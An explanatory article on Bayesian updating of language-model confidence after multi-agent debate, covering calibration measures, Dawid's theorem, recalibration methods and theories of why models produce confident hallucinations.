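# Bayesian updating on debate evidence when a language model's prior confidence is miscalibrated

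## What does it mean to update a model's confidence after a debate?

Bayesian updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Its textbook uses are medical tests and scientific hypotheses, and people who build systems out of large language models now apply it to the models' answers. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will answer almost any question, and there are ways to get a number from it that indicates how confident it is. Several models can then argue over the answer in a multi-agent debate, after which the model that gave the answer has either kept it or changed it. Somebody, or often another part of the software, must then decide how much to believe the answer, based on the confidence from before the debate and the way the debate went.

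Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a model's starting confidence with the evidence from a debate. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs can be wrong, especially the starting confidence, which can be high for answers that the model has made up.

### Bayes' rule for a single answer

The proposition at issue is "this answer is correct". Call it C. It concerns one particular answer to one particular question, and it is either true or false. Call the evidence E, for instance that the model kept its answer after another model challenged it. The probability of C before the debate, P(C), is the prior. The probability of C once the evidence is in, P(C | E), is the posterior. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers: how probable the evidence is if the answer is correct, P(E | C), and how probable it is if the answer is wrong, P(E | not C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's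 *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the form of the rule that suits this situation:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / ( P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C) )

The numerator of Bayes' rule covers the cases in which the answer is correct and the evidence appears. The denominator also includes the cases in which the evidence appears but the answer is wrong.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a proposition with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 60 percent is odds of 1.5. In this form,

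posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is P(E | C) / P(E | not C), the number of times more probable the evidence is if the answer is correct than if it is wrong. In medical screening it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the evidence looked.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

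posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the log-odds form mainly because it makes the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp. The same evidence always moves the log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started. This amount is called the weight of evidence. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Alan Turing with the theorem that the weights of several pieces of evidence add up if the pieces are independent of one another given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it is false. This condition, called conditional independence, is somewhat harder to satisfy in debates between similar models.

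Here is one clean update, with invented numbers. Suppose the prior is 60 percent. Suppose also that a model keeps its answer after a challenge with probability 0.8 if the answer is correct and 0.6 if it is wrong. Out of 1,000 such answers:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Answer was wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |
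| Share correct | 66.7% | 42.9% | 60% |

If the model keeps its answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 2, a probability of 66.7 percent. In log-odds, this update is 0.405 + 0.288 = 0.693. If the model changes its answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 42.9 percent.

Surviving the challenge raises the probability that the original answer is correct by less than seven percentage points here, because wrong answers survive so often. A change of answer is rarer but more informative. After a change, the original answer has a 42.9 percent probability of being correct. The new answer doesn't necessarily have the other 57.1 percent, since most questions have many wrong answers and the model may have moved from one to another. If the original answer survived a second challenger as well as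 the first, its probability would rise to 72.7 percent, but only if the two challenges were conditionally independent.

The 60 percent in the example is also assumed to be a calibrated prior, meaning that 60 percent of all answers for which the model indicates the same confidence are correct. This differs from the base rate, which is the share of correct answers in the whole set of questions, regardless of the model's confidence. Mortality figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the difference. Of about 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000, roughly 2.4 million died during the year, a base rate of 0.87 percent. Among those aged 75 or more, the rate was 8.2 percent. Someone who knows a person's age should start from the rate for that age. A model's confidence should likewise place an answer in a narrower group with its own error rate.

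### Reading a prior off a model

In practice, the starting number usually comes from the model itself. A prior signal is a number that someone reads from a model before the debate and treats as the model's confidence that its answer is correct.

Most prior signals begin with the way a model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) writes out as follows, with x for the question and y for an answer of T tokens:

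p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

The raw product of the token probabilities is a bad measure of confidence because it shrinks as the answer gets longer. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, however good the answer is. Researchers therefore summarise the token probabilities in other ways. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026), which scores models by how often their answers survive challenges, compares three prior signals.

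**Lowest token log-likelihood** is the logarithm of the probability of the least likely token in the answer. The assumption is that an answer is only as reliable as its least likely token.

**Perplexity** takes the whole answer into account:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, all earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over all T tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model gave probability 1 to every token it wrote, and it rises as those probabilities fall. A perplexity of 10 means a typical token probability of one in ten.

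**Self-reported confidence** needs no access to token probabilities. One asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "90%" or "fairly confident".

Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 (again invented). The product is 0.36, the lowest token log-likelihood is −0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the perplexity is 1.29. Asking the model how confident it is would give a fourth number. None of the four is obviously the prior, and perplexity isn't on a scale from 0 to 1.

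The scale can differ between models too. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, use token probabilities to let confident models skip the debate. They first tried one fixed cut-off for all models, but it worked poorly. They attribute this to vocabulary size, because a model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would show more uncertainty on this measure if it had more tokens. So they scaled the cut-off to the vocabulary size. That may be enough for deciding who debates, which depends only on which side of the cut-off an answer falls, but Bayes' rule requires an actual probability.

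### A probability of words

More fundamentally, these signals are not yet priors because the prior in Bayes' rule is the probability that a claim is true, while a token probability is only the probability that the model will write a particular token next.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that when a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even if the model is consistently confident in the claim itself. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect in multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. For example, "computer" and "PC" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so a correct option can score lower than a wrong one.

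One could measure a model's confidence in a claim by adding up the probabilities it gives to synonymous wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, works through a clinical case in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. With one prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. With another prompt that contains the same information, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. The total is clearly the better measure, but Dixon does not treat it as the probability that the patient is an urgent case. In his example, a correction fitted to other cases changes it to 0.51. Adding up probabilities is also feasible only when there are few wordings. Lin and colleagues note that the paraphrases of a complex claim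 are too numerous and too hard to delimit to sum over.

Self-reported confidence avoids the paraphrase problem because the model attaches its number to the claim rather than to a wording. But the number is itself text, and Dixon points out that it may reflect habits of rounding or of following instructions. Lin and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, appending "True/false" to the model's answer and reading off the probability of the token "True". All of these measures can carry information about whether the answer is right, but only a comparison with actual results can show how much, and on what scale. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities as a stand-in for a model's degree of belief in a proposition, but concede that it is unclear how accurate the stand-in is.

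### How a debate runs

The evidence in the update comes from multiagent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure in its now standard form. In a different procedure, also called debate and proposed earlier by Geoffrey Irving and others, models argue before a human judge.

1. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the question independently. In this setting each is an "agent".
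2. Each agent receives the answers and reasoning of the others, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may or may not be the old one.
4. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, add the common rule that it stops early if the agents reach a consensus.
5. If the agents still disagree at the end, some rule picks the final answer. According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), this is typically a majority vote.

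The rule used in the last step matters. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), consensus procedures did 2.8 percent better on knowledge questions, while voting did 13.2 percent better on reasoning tasks.

In an example from Du and colleagues, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gets its algebra wrong and answers that the total is 225. The other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. After reading the other's work, the first agent corrects its ruby count but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. After another round, it answers 595. The second agent keeps its answer throughout.

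Three copies of a ChatGPT model from early 2023 scored 81.8 percent on a hundred arithmetic problems after two rounds of debate. A single copy scored 67.0 percent, and a majority vote without debate scored 69.0 percent. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from the debate rather than from having more answers to count. But Du and colleagues also saw debates settle on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

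The most important event for updating is retention, in which a model keeps its answer after reading a challenge from another model, as the second agent did in the treasure-chest problem. Du and colleagues noticed that when all copies of a model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. They suggested that "ease of persuasion" might serve as a gauge of confidence. Jiang and colleagues pair one agent with one challenger at a time, record whether the agent keeps its answer, and call the outcome "posterior-style evidence". Turning such a record into a posterior in the strict sense requires knowing how often correct answers survive a challenge and how often wrong ones do, which the invented example assumed we knew.

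### A prior that cannot vouch for itself

One would also need the prior, which is hard to establish because language models hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the dictionary definition of a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm", but here the term means only a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

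Anyone who saw the three dates side by side would know that they cannot all be right, but someone who saw only one, with a confidence attached, would have no such warning. When Du and colleagues asked agents how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in each answer, even on questions where different copies of the same model had answered differently. If only one of those answers can be true, the reported confidences cannot all be calibrated priors. Jiang and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the question is hard for the model and the agents that are wrong may be confident while those that are right remain unsure.

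Bayes' rule provides no check on whether a prior is miscalibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this as an old question, the problem of the priors. The laws of probability require beliefs to be consistent with one another, but some consistent sets of beliefs are wildly wrong about the world. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior, which is too lenient for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A model could put 95 percent on the first of January and spread the other 5 percent over the rest of the year without breaking any law of probability. The 95 percent would enter the calculation exactly as the 60 percent did in the example, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

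## When is a confidence calibrated?

We can only tell whether a stated confidence of 95 percent is too high by checking many answers. A single answer is compatible with that number whether it is right or wrong, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) make this point in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of experiments on human judgement. They note that someone who gives 70 percent to a claim that turns out to be false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if he gives 70 percent to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, his probabilities are clearly miscalibrated.

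Write S for a prior signal on a scale from 0 to 1. The signal is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(correct | S = s) = s

The left side is the calibrated prior, so a signal is calibrated if its value equals the calibrated prior. Perplexity is not on a probability scale, but one could still get the calibrated prior from it by looking up the share of answers with a given perplexity that are correct.

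Whether a language model is calibrated also depends on what counts as correct. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes next-token calibration, which concerns predictions of the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions. Only semantic calibration matters for the prior here.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite sample is enough to compute the left side exactly, because the signal varies continuously and hardly any two answers share the same value. In practice, researchers draw a calibration curve, using steps described by Lichtenstein and colleagues. They collect many answers with known results, group those with similar confidences (such as 60 to 69 percent), and plot the share correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. Perfect calibration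 gives the diagonal, and answers are overconfident where the curve runs below it.

In one experiment reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants made 7,896 predictions about stock prices, each time spreading their probability over five ranges of movement. They put all of it on one range only 40 times and were right in 12 of those cases, so the calibration curve is at 30 percent where stated confidence is 100 percent.

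### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reports one of three confidences each time (the numbers are invented).

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 15 points |
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 70% | 20 points |

**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

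ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share correct in group b − mean confidence in group b |

Here the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Guo and colleagues use ECE as their main measure. It is easy to read, but it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups, since opposite errors inside one group cancel. Small groups are also noisy. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 80 percent, the share correct among 20 such answers will typically differ from 80 percent by about nine points by chance.

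**The Brier score** needs no groups. It is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.258. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts, and in its two-part form the split is

Brier score = Σ (n_b / N) × (s_b − c_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × c_b (1 − c_b)

where s_b is the stated confidence in group b and c_b is the share correct. The first sum measures calibration. In the table it is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.025. The other sum, called refinement, is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.2475 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.233. It doesn't involve the stated numbers at all, only how well the groups separate correct answers from wrong ones. It would be zero if every group were either all correct or all wrong.

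A forecaster who ignores the questions and says 60 percent every time has an ECE of zero, because 600 of the 1,000 answers are correct. His Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it refinement, which is better than the model's 0.258. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) mentions the same strategy in weather forecasting, where someone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated.

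The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, and the model has 0.59. Replacing the model's confidences of 50, 70 and 90 percent with 50, 55 and 70 percent would leave its AUROC at 0.59, because the ranking would stay the same, but would lower its Brier score to 0.233, which is better than the base-rate forecaster's.

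A model can also discriminate perfectly between correct and wrong answers while being miscalibrated. If it reported 20 percent confidence on every correct answer and 10 percent on every wrong one, anyone who used those numbers as priors in Bayes' rule would get badly wrong posteriors.

### Dawid's theorem

The measures above require knowing the correct answers. Dawid found that a coherent forecaster must be certain beforehand that his own forecasts will be calibrated.

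Dawid considers a forecaster who states a probability each day for an event on the following day, such as rain in Denver, and who knows by then how all his earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is coherent because all his forecasts come from one overall probability distribution, updated on what he has learned so far. Dawid assumes nothing else about the distribution, so it may be an absurd description of the weather.

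To test the forecaster, one picks a set of days and compares the share on which it rained with his average forecast for those days. Dawid calls the selection admissible if the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knew when he made the forecast. One may take every day, or every day with a forecast near 30 percent, or every day that follows a rainy one. The theorem then runs as follows. For any admissible selection that continues indefinitely, the forecaster gives probability one to

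(share of selected days with rain) − (average forecast on those days) → 0

To see why, let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the forecast. When the forecaster states f, he expects Y − f to be zero on average, given everything he knows. Selecting days doesn't change this, because each choice depends only on what he already knows. Dawid adds up these differences, giving the n-th selected day a weight of 1/n. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Its expected square never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41, so the total converges. A standard lemma then shows that the unweighted average of the differences goes to zero.

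The argument fails if the selection can depend on the outcome. Someone who picked only the dry days would find a rain frequency of zero, whatever the forecasts were.

Dawid called the implications of his theorem "destructive" for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible person rules out being so. But a coherent forecaster gives his own miscalibration probability zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. If 80 percent of the temperatures in Denver came out above his median forecasts, he would have to attribute it to luck. This violates what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to anything that could happen. Dawid concluded that a forecaster with a bad record should distrust his own distribution and change it, even though the change is incoherent.

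In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was not alarmed by it, since even a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. He also objected that no finite record can contradict a belief about an infinite one, so a poor record does not make a forecaster's certainty about his own calibration incoherent. But that certainty is no evidence that he is calibrated, since the forecaster in the rain example is just as certain.

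Dawid doubted that any distribution could learn from its own record and end up calibrated whatever happened, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. For any forecaster, Oakes constructs a climate in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. When the forecast probability of rain is a, and a is at most one half, it rains with probability a + ½. When a is higher, it rains with probability 1 − a. So it rains on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 80 percent. Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of questions, and a good record on one set doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

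The theorem also depends on feedback, which a language model working through a list of questions usually doesn't get. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered forecasters who never learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. A forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if he also regards them as independent. Suppose he takes 1,000 claims from one book and believes that the book is either entirely right, with probability 80 percent, or entirely wrong. He can coherently give each claim a probability of 80 percent, but he expects either all of the claims or none of them to be true, not 80 percent of them. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, had already argued that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see two events as independent, because one bad miss gives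 them reason to doubt their other forecasts.

### Why wrong answers alone can't show overconfidence

Dawid's restriction on selection matters a lot for hallucinations, because a natural way to study them is to collect wrong answers and check how confident the model was. This selects cases by their outcome, like picking only the dry days in the rain example.

A forecaster's wrong answers alone can't show whether he is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80 percent on 1,000 answers is wrong on 200 of them. Someone who looked only at those 200 would see a forecaster who was 80 percent sure and never right. A better-informed forecaster who says 95 percent on 1,000 answers, and is also calibrated, is wrong on only 50, but he looks worse on this test because his average confidence in his mistakes is 95 percent.

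Even when a model's confidence varies between answers, its calibration can't be judged from only the wrong answers or only the correct ones. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 90 percent confidence to 500 answers, 70 percent to 300 and 50 percent to 200. It gets 50, 90 and 100 of them wrong, respectively. Its mean confidence is about 66 percent on the wrong answers, which makes it look overconfident, and about 79 percent on the correct ones, which makes it look underconfident.

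Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, advises grouping forecasts by what they predicted and then looking at the average outcome in each group. Grouping them by outcome can make even an ideal forecast look biased. For example, nobody can predict negative supermarket sales, so the items that sold nothing on a given day had forecasts above zero and were all over-forecast.

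Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that grouping forecasts by outcome can reverse which forecaster appears better. They simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who added 2.5 to each of the first's forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the first's was 1.35 and the second's was 1.16.

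*HACK* (2025) reports that when models had the relevant knowledge, between 9 and 43 percent of their hallucinations came with high certainty. This estimates how many of these hallucinations would be missed by checking for low certainty. It doesn't establish that the certainty was too high, because calibration also depends on how many answers the model gets right at the same confidence. A model that gets 100 answers wrong at a stated confidence of 90 percent is perfectly calibrated at that level if it also gets 900 right, but badly overconfident if it gets only 100 right, since it is then correct half the time.

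*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports confidence separately for correct and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers usually had lower confidence, though it was still high in many settings, and for one DeepSeek configuration the two averages were nearly identical. This is evidence about discrimination, and a model with identical averages might still be calibrated, as the base-rate forecaster is. The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' results, because sorting questions by how many of six agents were correct also selects on the outcome.

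There is evidence that language models are often poorly calibrated. But to show that a model is overconfident, one has to select its answers without knowing which are right. The 40 stock predictions made with complete certainty are a fair test because which predictions were chosen depended only on the stated probability.

Selection can also happen earlier, when someone writes the questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a test with too many "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, will make almost anyone look overconfident. In their own experiments, people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but the researchers had sorted the questions by how many people answered correctly, which could have produced the pattern. So they made one hard and one easy test from old questions and gave them to new participants. The pattern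 was essentially the same, which suggests that the sorting had not produced it. Across 16 of their experiments, the share correct ranged from 43 to 92 percent while mean confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent, so people adjusted their confidence to difficulty, but not enough.

### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration can be checked within groups defined by other features as well as confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 percent confidence to each of 1,000 answers about people's birthdays, 500 about famous people and 500 about obscure ones. It is right on 95 percent of the questions about famous people and 65 percent of those about obscure people. Overall it is right on 80 percent, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But anyone can see whether a question is about a famous person, so no one should use 80 percent as the prior for either group. For an obscure person, the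 prior odds that the answer is right should be 1.86 rather than 4.

In a 1960 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, five listeners tried to identify words through noise and rated their confidence. They appeared well calibrated on average across all the words, but they were overconfident on words that were hard to make out and underconfident on easy ones.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduces a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration to hold in many possibly overlapping subgroups at once. One way to measure failures is to compute the ECE separately in each subgroup and report the largest, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls MaxECE. In the birthday example, MaxECE is 0.15, although the overall ECE is zero. Dividing by the subgroup's size is important because a small group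 hardly affects an overall average, however bad its calibration.

Finer groups give more relevant priors, but they also contain fewer answers, so the frequencies become less reliable. A model also cannot reasonably be expected to be calibrated in every conceivable group. One such group consists of exactly the wrong answers, and to be calibrated there, the model would have to give each of them a probability of zero, which would require knowing which answers are wrong. A reasonable standard is calibration in groups that someone could identify before seeing the answer key, such as those defined by topic, length or the obscurity of the person in question.

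### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If a signal discriminates but is on the wrong scale, one can try to convert it with a formula fitted to answers whose results are known. **Platt scaling** does this with two numbers, a and b. In terms of the log-odds z of the stated confidence,

corrected log-odds = a × z + b

so a stretches or shrinks the log-odds and b shifts them all by the same amount. **Temperature scaling** uses a single number, the temperature T:

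corrected log-odds = z / T

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50 percent, and a temperature below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 100. With more than two options, one divides each option's raw score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. This keeps the options in the same order, so the model's chosen answer doesn't change. The temperature setting that controls how varied a chatbot's writing is uses the same formula, but the user sets it by hand.

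Fitting means choosing the numbers that make the known results most probable. For the 1,000 answers in the table, the best temperature is about 2.75. It leaves 50 percent unchanged and lowers 70 and 90 percent to 58 and 69 percent. The actual shares of correct answers were 55 and 70 percent, so adjusting the temperature alone corrects most of the miscalibration.

Temperature scaling often works about as well on real classifiers. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A far more flexible method, with thousands of parameters, increased it to 25.5 percent because it fitted random noise in a small sample.

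Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They also describe one way it can fail. If the model makes no mistakes on the answers used for fitting, the best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into certainty. A perfect score can easily occur by chance in a small sample, and one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

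Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence across 50 percent. If a model's confidence is 60 percent on answers that are right only 40 percent of the time, no temperature will correct it, but Platt scaling can, for example with a = 1 and b = −0.81. Neither method can separate answers with the same stated confidence. In the birthday example, the best fit for both methods changes nothing, so answers about famous and obscure people all stay at 80 percent. Whether to recalibrate a confidence before using it as a prior is a further question, partly because Dawid held that a coherent forecaster could not recalibrate his own sequential forecasts.

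## Why are language models confident in answers they have made up?

A model can hallucinate and still be well calibrated. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, picks a date at random and gives it a confidence of 1 in 365. It will almost always be wrong, but its confidence matches its chance of being right. Conversely, a program that looks up chemical symbols in a database never makes one up, but it would be badly miscalibrated if it reported 50 percent confidence each time.

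The best-developed theory of why language models produce false answers doesn't explain why they attach high confidence to those answers. According to this theory, a model that has learned to predict text well must produce some falsehoods because it is calibrated.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which is the kind of model the theory is about. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions usefully, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

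In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so a model can't distinguish it from a falsehood if the training data didn't include it. They also assume that the training text contains no errors and that the world doesn't change.

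In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements that it writes with probability z each have, on average, a frequency of z in real text. They define calibration for statements because calibration on single tokens guarantees very little. Trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two, are calibrated token by token but mostly write gibberish.

Their argument runs as follows.

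1. Some true statements are missing from the training text. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing shows how many: the share of new facts in further text is about equal to the share of the sample that consists of facts seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 statements are facts that occur only once, about 20 percent of further statements will be new.
2. A calibrated model must give the unseen statements at least roughly this much probability in total. A model that only repeated its training text would never write a falsehood, but it would give new facts a probability of zero, so it would be miscalibrated.
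3. Nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods. Almost all of the probability on unseen statements therefore goes to falsehoods.

With a probability of at least 99 percent over possible training sets, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large.

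The bound varies by type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of its lunch reports. References to published articles usually appear in many places, so the bound for them is close to zero. Models have invented references anyway, so there must be another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possibility.

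### Recognising a false statement

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know" by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them.

In the recognition task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any base model can do this task by marking a statement as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let "iiv" (for "is it valid") be the share of statements that it misclassifies, and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

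error rate when writing ≥ 2 × iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The calibration term δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

To prove this, suppose a fraction f of all possible errors lie above the threshold and a fraction m of real text lies below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with probability at least f. By the definition of δ, the model writes statements below the threshold with probability at least m − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| there. The model therefore writes errors below the threshold with probability at least m − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least f + m − |V|/|E| − δ, and f + m is twice the misclassification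 rate because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for the text x. Suppose statements with probabilities above the threshold make up 70 percent of the model's output but only 60 percent of real text. Lowering their probabilities by a small common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the average loss. Training corrects errors this simple, so a well-trained base model should have little of this error left. But δ concerns a single threshold, so a small δ is a much weaker property than a small expected calibration error (ECE). For example, a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero.

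Birthdays show how large the bound can be. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about half a percent. If a birthday never appears in the training text, no method can tell the right date from a wrong one. For birthdays in general, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

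The singleton rate is the share of training examples that give the birthday of someone who appears only once. If N, the number of training examples, is 100 million and the singleton rate is 20 percent, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus δ. This bound is nearly tight, because some calibrated model would err on only about 20 percent.

Language models can also make errors when no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute the error to a poor model for the task, since language models process text as tokens rather than letters, and note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably.

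### A calibrated guess has low confidence

None of this explains why a model would be confident in an answer it made up. A calibrated base model that never saw a person's birthday in training spreads its probability over the whole year, so any date it writes has a probability of about 1 in 365. Someone who could read the token probabilities would see that the date was a guess. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai look like draws from such a distribution, though three answers are too few to tell how wide it was.

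The theory also doesn't imply that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text poorly, so it isn't calibrated in their sense. Developers can give up this kind of calibration in post-training to reduce hallucination, but post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

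### How right-or-wrong grading raises confidence

Both of Kalai's papers reprint two plots that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. The plots compare the probabilities the model gave to the options in a multiple-choice test with how often those options were correct. The probabilities matched these frequencies closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. The plots are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover one model choosing between four listed options, which is much easier than producing a date or a name without any options.

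Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and, given what the model has learned, the first is right with probability 60 percent and the second with probability 40 percent. In pretraining, the loss is lowest if the model assigns them exactly those probabilities. Now suppose reinforcement learning gives the model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model gives the two answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. If it always gives the first, it averages 0.60. Training for this score therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100 percent, although that answer is still right only 60 percent of the time.

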